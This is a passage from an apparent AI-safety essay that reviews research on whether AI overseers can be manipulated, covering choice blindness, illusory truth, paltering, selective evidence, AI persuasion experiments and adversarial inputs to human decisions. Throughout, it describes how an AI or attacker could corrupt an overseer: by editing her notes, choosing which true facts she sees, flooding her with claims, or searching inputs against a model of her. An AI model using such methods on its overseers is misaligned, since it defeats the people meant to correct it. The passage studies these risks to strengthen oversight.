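People who have changed their minds may not remember that they ever thought differently. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), who asked high-school students for their views on 30 social issues. One was busing children to schools in other districts to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students met in groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, came with prepared arguments and persistently took the other side.

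The students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered accurately. Among those who had, the original supporters of busing recalled, on average, that they had been against it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position, though many said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

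Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found something similar in 1970, when they had students write essays against their own opinions. The students' views shifted towards what they had written, but they reported having already held their new views a week earlier. Both experiments are old, but they compared people's recollections with their earlier answers, so the results don't depend on a theory of how the mind works.

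This is a good reason for an overseer to write down each verdict and her reasons for it. If somebody gradually persuades her to accept something she used to reject, she may not remember having rejected it, but the record will show the change. In the choice blindness experiments, however, people often trusted a false record even though their memory was right. Anyone who can edit an overseer's notes may therefore be able to change her opinions as well as hide the change.

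### The bias blind spot

People can accept that all this happens and still think it happens only to others. Nisbett and Wilson asked the psychologist Elliot Aronson what participants said when he explained the theory behind one of his experiments. He said that participants typically found it very plausible and thought many people had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not.

Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). When they described several common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, people rated themselves as less subject to them than the average American. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read that most people do this because of a bias. Most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate or too modest. Pronin's later work suggests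 that this happens because people judge others by what they do but judge themselves partly by looking inward, and conclude that they are unbiased when they find no trace of bias.

Johansson and colleagues described a hypothetical experiment with swapped photographs to people who had just missed every swap in a real one, and 84 per cent of them said they would have noticed. An employer who asks candidates whether they would notice an attempt to manipulate them should therefore expect most to say yes, including those who would not notice.

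### Noticing without saying so

Someone who explains a choice she never made may know that something is wrong without saying so, because she thinks she pressed the wrong button or doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that a more sensitive test would probably have detected more awareness, and had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. They wanted to know what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious.

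Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people had hidden awareness of swaps made to their choices. Forty-one people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program swapped eight of each person's choices. People objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. They picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked only about 3 per cent of the unswapped pairs.

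Ten people had said nothing about the swaps during the experiment. Nine of them explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing those pictures. People's pupils, which widen in surprise, also widened after swaps they did not report.

The result was much weaker in a second study, which used faces like those in the original experiment. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils widened even after swaps they neither reported nor identified, which might mean that they noticed and forgot, or that the brain registers a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Identifying a swap later doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time, because they may have worked it out from their memory of the pictures. Both samples were small, and Grassi and colleagues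 say that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use card tricks.

Even so, this is a serious challenge to the early detection rates, though less so to the political experiments. Politeness might explain why people defended a false answer in front of an experimenter, but it doesn't easily explain why their written answers still showed a shift a week later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people who were unsure may have knowingly changed their minds and later forgotten their original view. If so, they had some insight at the time, but the false feedback still changed what they thought.

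The two explanations call for different protections. An overseer who doesn't notice a problem needs an independent check, but one who notices and keeps quiet needs an easy way to say that something looks wrong and an employer who welcomes such reports.

Better questioning may also help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert guided people in describing how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps, whereas people usually detect about one in five without it. Petitmengin and colleagues agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but conclude that they can access the process through particular mental acts.

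The improvement is large, but a person can detect a swap just by remembering which face she chose, and she could still be wrong about why she chose it. The original experiments have the same limit, because someone who misses a swap has lost track of her choice but may still know her reasons for it. The invented explanations are better evidence that people don't know their reasons.

A feeling that something has gone wrong can also mislead. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that when people reached an outcome they had wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it with very high confidence. An overseer's sense that somebody has tampered with her decision is worth investigating, but it may be mistaken.

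### Hidden reasons and malign conduct

Despite these criticisms, the experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them and can argue fluently for a position that someone else has given them. This supports one step of the argument for hidden weaknesses, because an attack that worked this way would leave the overseer with reasons that seemed her own. The experiments don't show how much of human judgement is opaque, because the researchers chose situations where they expected people to go wrong.

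None of these people acted malignly. They misjudged stockings, defended the wrong photograph or argued for a policy they had opposed, and nobody depended on the result. If somebody altered an overseer's log to show that she had approved a model she had rejected, she might defend the approval in good faith. Her honest mistake could do great harm, but she could still be (ε, C)-benign.

An overseer can also make the right decision while being wrong about her reasons for it. She might reject a dangerous design because it resembles one that failed years ago, but sincerely believe she rejected it because of a calculation she hardly looked at. To make her malign, an attacker would have to change her goals and get her to act on the new ones. In the moral and political experiments, people who had held their original view strongly were more likely to correct a false answer, and an overseer ought to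 hold her commitment to the people she serves at least as strongly.

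## Experiments on slogans and selectively true statistics

In the choice blindness experiments, people changed their opinions although nobody had argued for the change. Slogans and statistics, by contrast, are open attempts to persuade. A slogan contains almost no evidence, so it has to persuade by other means, such as repetition or wording. A statistic is evidence, but even an accurate one can mislead if the person who chose it left out others that point the opposite way.

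### Repetition

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) gave students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each statement was true. Twenty statements, some true and some false, appeared on every list. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while the average for statements that appeared only once stayed the same. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

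Researchers long assumed that repetition could not make a false statement seem truer to people who knew the right answer. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using false statements such as the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repeated statements seemed truer even to people who later showed they knew the correct answer. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes rely on how familiar a statement feels instead of what they know.

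Half a point on a seven-point scale is a small change, and people have little reason to think hard about saris. Someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" still doesn't believe the statement. The effect also applies only to slogans that make a claim. Each repetition may make "They would do it to you" seem truer, but an order can't seem true or false. For an overseer, dull factual claims are a greater risk. If every report mentions in passing that a system is isolated from the internet, she may stop thinking of this as something to check.

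### Framing

Wording can also change a decision when the facts stay the same. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When people read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it. Only 22 per cent of a second group chose it when they read that "400 people will die". *JANUS* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI systems slant accurate information towards a goal, also cites evidence that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them.

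A careful reader can convert one of Tversky and Kahneman's descriptions into the other by subtracting 200 from 600, because both contain the same information. An overseer could therefore protect herself by restating every choice in the opposite terms before deciding. Restating doesn't help when a message leaves facts out, because she can't infer the missing facts from the rest.

### Short political messages

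Political campaigns spend heavily on short messages, but most of the evidence suggests that these achieve very little. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments testing 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They also looked for large effects hidden by the average, for example among voters of one party, in closely fought states or from attack advertisements, but found similarly small effects in every case.

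Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, phone calls and letters. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. They found larger effects when campaigns contacted people long before an election and researchers measured their opinions immediately, but these effects had faded by election day.

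In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from findings like these that people are not gullible. They compare a message with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and change their minds mainly when they hear good arguments. Mass persuasion therefore usually fails unless the audience was already inclined to agree. Mercier adds that people who repeat a rumour seldom act as if they fully believed it.

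However, a presidential election is an unusually hard test, because voters have already heard a great deal about the candidates, often from both sides. Short messages have larger effects on opinions about policies that people have thought about less. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments that a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that states charge their residents. It measured support straight after the video, so the effect may not have lasted.

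An overseer faces both kinds of question. Her commitment to the people she serves should be at least as settled as a voter's choice of party, so a slogan is unlikely to change it. But she may never have considered whether a new training method is safe, and a short message could change her opinion on that much more.

### Misleading people with true statements

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied what they call *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from keeping quiet because the speaker actively misleads. For example, a seller whose car has failed to start twice this month might, when asked if it is reliable, say that it started perfectly in yesterday's frost.

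In two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to lying. According to Time, more than half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. Fradera describes an experiment in which a buyer misled a seller about plans to develop a property commercially. Paltering gave people false beliefs just as lying did, and participants who learned the truth judged the two equally bad and didn't want to deal with either buyer again. Paltering therefore benefits negotiators in the short term but risks losing them future deals if the other side finds out.

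One of the researchers was Francesca Gino. A Harvard investigation found that she had committed misconduct in other papers, which she disputes. Three of the other four researchers say that she was involved in collecting data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know, according to *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page where Gino's collaborators record who collected the data. So the six main experiments probably don't depend on Gino's data.

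Selected facts can do widespread harm even when nobody intends to deceive. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected American Facebook users in early 2021. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how a sample of headlines affected people's intention to get vaccinated, and used the results to predict the effects of the remaining headlines. They then combined each link's predicted effect with the number of people who had seen it.

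Each view of a post that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more than a view of an unflagged post did. But few people saw the flagged posts, and the researchers estimated that unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about vaccines reduced that intention 46 times as much overall. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after vaccination. VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of a story's influence was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

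One such headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million people. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how many people had been vaccinated and how many would have died anyway. Of a million American adults of all ages, roughly 400 die in a typical two weeks. A newspaper that reports one such death and none of the millions of uneventful vaccinations can badly mislead readers about the risk, even if every word is true.

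The 46-fold figure is an estimate built from several others. It is about intentions to vaccinate, not actual vaccinations, and it depends mostly on how many people saw each post. It is good evidence that checking individual claims misses most of the harm, but not that accurate stories persuade people better than false ones.

Charts allow the same kind of selection. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) describes how people can use public data websites to choose the dates, scale and comparisons that make a trend look unusually good or bad, and then share the chart. An overseer who checks the numbers in such a chart will find them correct.

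When nobody punishes lying, though, persuaders also lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analyses 3,563 conversations in which a person or an AI tried to get someone to choose a particular answer. When the persuader was an AI, 51 per cent of conversations contained a false statement and 37 per cent a true but misleading one. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones. But human judges and AI judges both agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. If overseers catch and penalise false statements much more reliably than misleading ones, an AI in training has an incentive to replace false statements with misleading ones.

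### A worked example of selection

Suppose researchers have done 20 equally good studies of whether a safety test works. Ten favour the test and ten don't. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the test works and each unfavourable one halves them. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and reads all 20 therefore ends at 50 per cent.

Now an advocate shows her only five of the favourable studies. If she takes them as a fair sample, she doubles the odds five times, from 1 to 1 up to

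2⁵ = 32 to 1,

which is a probability of 97 per cent. All five studies are genuine, and her arithmetic is right.

A second reader knows that the advocate had 20 studies to choose from and would show five favourable ones if he could find them, so she learns only that at least five of the 20 were favourable. If the test works, each study has a two-thirds chance of being favourable, and at least five almost certainly will be. If it doesn't, each study still has a one-third chance, and at least five will be favourable about 85 per cent of the time. Her odds that the test works therefore rise only from 1 to 1/0.85, or about 1.18, and her probability from 50 to 54 per cent.

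The same five studies are worth more or less depending on how many others exist.

| Studies the advocate could choose from | Chance of at least five favourable if the test works | Chance if it doesn't | What the second reader should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 10 | 92% | 21% | 81% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 85% | 54% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |

With 40 studies, an advocate can find five favourable ones almost regardless of the truth, so showing them proves nothing.

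General suspicion isn't enough to protect a reader. A third reader who assumes that the advocate has shown every favourable study he could find will conclude that the other 15 were unfavourable. Her estimate will fall to 0.1 per cent, which is further from the right answer than 97 per cent is. To interpret selected evidence correctly, a reader has to know how much evidence there was and how the advocate chose from it. An overseer can sometimes get this information, for example by requiring developers to register every test before they run it, but not by checking the studies she has been shown more carefully.

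### Persuasive conversations with AI

Conversational AI can produce relevant facts much faster than a person can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a chosen position. In the average condition, agreement with that position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than among people who had no persuasive conversation.

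Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation or tailoring over a generic message, but the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger.

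Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in three national elections, with about 2,300 people in the United States, 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. A conversation with an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Both American effects are small, but the 3.9-point shift is several times that of a typical campaign advertisement. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it did not need to hide its purpose.

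More recent models are also more persuasive than campaign videos tested in the same kind of survey. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5. Telling the AI to concentrate on information made some models more persuasive but GPT-4.1 less so.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the topics. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale.

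| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Additional shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per message and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as little and as slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An employer could likewise limit how much an AI may write to its overseer, but this would only bring the AI down to the level of a world-class debater.

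Christiano's confidence in overseers rests partly on the claim that people can't reliably exploit a careful person, and these results weaken that claim. A careful person may have been safe from human persuaders because a human can produce only so many arguments in an hour.

### The number of claims and their accuracy

In the same experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. The average number of claims in each experimental condition explained 89 per cent of the differences in how persuasive the conditions were, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. These comparisons cover only 13 conditions, so they can't prove that the number of claims causes persuasion, but they fit the results of restricting the AI. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between their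 suspicion that it had lied and the share of its claims that were inaccurate was 0.05.

The pattern was similar in the 2025 experiments, where 81 per cent of the AI's claims were accurate overall, but the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive. Models may also be less accurate on one side of an argument. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on these experiments and those by Lin and colleagues, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that this can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when a model is told to be truthful.

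*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI limited to accurate claims would persuade people equally well of true and false conclusions, as it would if accuracy made no difference. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects.

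The researchers then told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. It lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against the theory, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6 when told to argue for it. So the truth had an advantage when the AI was told to be accurate. Part of the change came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief about two-thirds as much as before, although only about 6 per cent of its claims were false.

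This experiment is the most direct evidence that selectively true information can mislead people in a conversation. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers can't flag technically accurate claims, and that software for detecting AI deception may have the same problem. The evidence is limited, though, because a few false claims remained and the participants had chosen theories they were already half inclined to believe. An overseer should start with more knowledge of her subject, and she can ask for opposing evidence.

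After the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims and reduced belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. To correct someone misled by selected facts, a person would instead have to know which facts were missing and supply them.

Before participants talked to an AI, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of the 3,208 that language models can be made to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in their opinions. Telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable further effect. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI, but the experiments didn't test whether it made people ignore good arguments. A warned overseer could discount honest evidence too heavily, like the third reader in the worked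 example.

### Persistence and everyday use

The effects mostly fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with human experts again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for an overseer who has to decide on the day, because she might approve a model's release an hour after a misleading conversation, before the effect has worn off.

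All these experiments paid people to discuss a particular subject. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, one open conversation about the policy moved other participants' opinions by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by 1 percentage point after the eight weeks of quiet persuasion and by 21 points after the open conversation.

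Four in ten users in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the rarity of these mentions wasn't the whole explanation, because people whose usual topics led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded than others. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

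This is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change the politics of everyone who uses its chatbot. It is less reassuring about overseers, because their job is to read what an AI has written about the question they have to decide. Their situation is closer to the single open conversation, repeated every working day, and they cannot stop reading just because the AI seems biased.

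### From opinions to actions

An attacker who wants a malign act must change what the overseer does as well as what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a short conversation with an AI. In two experiments, the AI raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

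The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The version that concentrated on information was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight at getting people to sign, although it still increased signing substantially. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. A test that measures only an overseer's opinions could therefore miss an attack that gets her to act on an attitude she already has, such as a long-standing resentment of her employer.

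Signing a petition about nuclear disarmament or animal welfare is easy, legal and, to most people, harmless, but people seem more careful when an action could embarrass them. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of them by 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theories raised it by at most about 9 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any of the models. This supports Mercier's point that people accept a claim in private more readily than they act on it.

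### Average effects and worst cases

The (ε, C)-benign condition concerns the best attack on a particular person, but most of these experiments measure the average effect of a typical message on a large group. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and the rest did not move. The second result would be much worse for anyone who needs every overseer to be secure.

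Costello and colleagues report the spread of changes in belief as well as the average. When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory with its safeguards removed, 7 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points towards believing it. One participant who talked to the ordinary version went from 49 to 99 per cent confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Some of this spread arises because people fill in scales inconsistently. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less, so choosing overseers who have experience with AI might give an employer some protection.

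Mercier's argument also concerns what usually happens. He discusses the 2016 rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. Nearly everyone who said they believed it did nothing, and one believer left the restaurant a one-star review. But one man took a rifle there and fired it. It is true that the public seldom acts on rumours, but if an overseer's ε has to be one in a million, even one such person among a hundred thousand believers is ten times the limit.

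Coppock and colleagues looked for variation and found very little, which is better evidence about the worst case than an average alone would be. But they tested only 49 advertisements. If these were a random sample of what campaigns could produce, and none was exceptionally powerful, up to about 6 per cent of possible advertisements could still be exceptionally powerful, at 95 per cent confidence, and an attacker with a large budget could test thousands.

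The AI experiments involved a slightly larger search for persuasive messages. In some conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. This increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points for openly available models and by less for the leading commercial ones. They estimated a shift of 15.9 points when they combined the most effective choices of model, instructions and training, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These shifts are far above the average, but the search was tiny compared with the millions of messages an attacker could try on a model of one particular overseer.

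The experiments also used a much weaker definition of success than the condition does, since nobody tried to turn participants against people they had agreed to serve. To show with 95 per cent confidence that even one fixed message corrupts fewer than one overseer in a thousand, researchers would have to try it on about 3,000 overseers without corrupting any of them. They would then have to repeat the test for every other message an attacker might choose.

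## Experiments that search for inputs which mislead people

Researchers have tested attackers that use a model of people's responses to search for effective inputs, then try only the best ones on real people. The inputs were rewards, photographs, explanations and advertisements. Each attacker worked within some limit, so the results come closer to the (ε, C)-benign condition than average persuasion effects do.

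### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for finding inputs that mislead people. They first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and trained a small neural network, the *learner model*, to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second AI, the *adversary*, to control what happened in the task so that the learner model behaved as the researchers wanted. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on people. Finally, the adversary controlled the task for new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model was fed each person's choices as they made them, and the adversary used its running summary of those choices to adapt to that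 person.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between a left square and a right square, and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It aimed to make people prefer one side, the target, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each side. The learner model came from data on 484 people. When the adversary was tested on 157 new people, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

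Simulations showed that the adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly. Once someone had settled on that side, it placed rewards on the other side, where the person was unlikely to find them. If the person strayed, it briefly placed more rewards on the target. Every smiley face was genuine, and both sides held the same number of rewards. People formed a false impression because the adversary influenced which rewards they found, much as an advocate chooses which studies a reader sees.

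The adversary had much less control and information in the second task. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. After training on data from 770 people, it caused 139 new people to make 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, which is reasonable for estimating an average but removes some of the people who matter most for estimating the worst case.

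The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person playing the investor received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to an adversary playing the trustee. The experimenter tripled the gift, and the trustee chose how much to send back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The same method can be used to help people as well as to attack them. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than the random trustee did.

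In the choice between squares, the adversary did better against the learner model (76 per cent) than against people (70 per cent). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new participants may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn that a model of ordinary behaviour may predict badly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. This is an obstacle for anyone who wants to attack an overseer by practising on a model of her.

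The attack also depended on having the right kind of model. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, made that algorithm choose the target 73 per cent of the time. When the same adversary was used against the model of human choices, that model chose the target only 58 per cent of the time. The learner models were small, with at most ten units in their main layer, but they predicted people well enough for the attacks to work.

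### Steering choices with a hand-written rule

An attacker may not need a neural network. The task with two squares was also the basis for an international competition to steer people's choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe an entry they designed by hand on the theory that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, and so on, and broke the pattern if the person tried the other square. The 262 people who faced it chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as those who faced the trained adversary.

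Participants won about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the two sides won 28, while the others averaged 24.6. So the attack made people worse off even though they were trying to earn as much as they could.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organisers, reports instead that quantitative models of choice steered people more successfully than psychological principles. The two articles may be comparing different entries, since some could respond to each choice while others followed a schedule fixed in advance. In either case, people with a good theory did about as well as an automated search in this very simple task. That may not hold for language, where there are far more possible inputs to search.

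People varied widely around the average. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target no more than half the time, while others chose it almost always. Neither experiment offers a way to tell beforehand which kind of person an overseer is.

### Altered photographs

The small changes to photographs that mislead one image classifier often mislead others too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes also affect people. The researchers added a layer to each of ten neural networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten networks at once. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about 63 or 71 milliseconds and had to say, for example,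 whether it showed a cat or a dog.

For comparison, the researchers turned some of the alterations upside down before adding them, which changed the photographs about as much but hardly affected the networks. People made more errors when the alterations were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same experiment and puts the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that had been altered towards "dog". They picked the intended animal more often than chance, but the effect was clear only when they answered quickly. The alterations generally didn't fool people who had as long as they liked.

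More time does not remove the effect completely, however. In three further experiments, each with about 390 people, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side with no time limit. In one, people might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, people chose the intended picture 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In the experiment with the omelette pictures, they chose it 52 per cent of the time even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of about 256. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose it 85 per cent of the time.

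Google DeepMind (2024) reports that participants typically said their choice felt arbitrary. Their judgement was therefore slightly predictable to an attacker in a way they could not detect. The hidden signal had its effect when people had no better basis for choosing, but when they had to name the object in one picture, they made few errors even with the largest alterations in these experiments.

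*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* questions whether people and machines see the same things in adversarial images, because their apparent agreement can depend on which answers an experiment offers. People might agree with a classifier that an orange curve is a volcano if the other options look nothing like the curve, but not if they include a table lamp and a missile. Veerabadran and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their participants chose differently between the same two pictures when asked about a different target.

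### Larger effects from a better model

People are less resistant to these attacks than the 2-point effect might suggest. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they designed the alterations with a different kind of network, trained to resist small changes to images. They chose this kind because such networks seem to respond to pictures more as people do.

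The researchers measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On this scale, two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130, and random alterations of up to 30 hardly affect what people see. The attacker's alterations were also limited to 30. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animals. Alterations designed by an ordinary network hardly affected their choices. When a resistant network designed the alterations, people failed to name the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the alterations were meant to make people name a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

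The photograph experiments are a serious reason for caution about Christiano's estimate that 10⁸ random queries would probably contain no attack on a careful person. People looked secure when tested with random changes to photographs or with changes found using the wrong model, but a better model then found changes that misled people for most of the photographs. Language may be different, but a failure to find attacks there may also show only that the testers' model of people is poor.

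Some of the 90 per cent may not be error. If an attacker adds enough of a dog to a picture of a frog, "dog" becomes a reasonable description. Elsayed and colleagues considered this problem in their own experiment. They argued that they had fooled people, since viewers with no time limit still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the original label, and their longest viewing time was under a second. Persuasion raises the same problem, because someone who is persuaded to change their answer may not be making an error.

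### Explanations designed to mislead

An overseer is more likely to read an AI's explanation than to look at flashing photographs. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studied people who made decisions with an AI's advice. Depending on the task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, judged someone's income, or decided whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw the AI's recommendation and scores for how much each detail, such as age or criminal record, had contributed to it.

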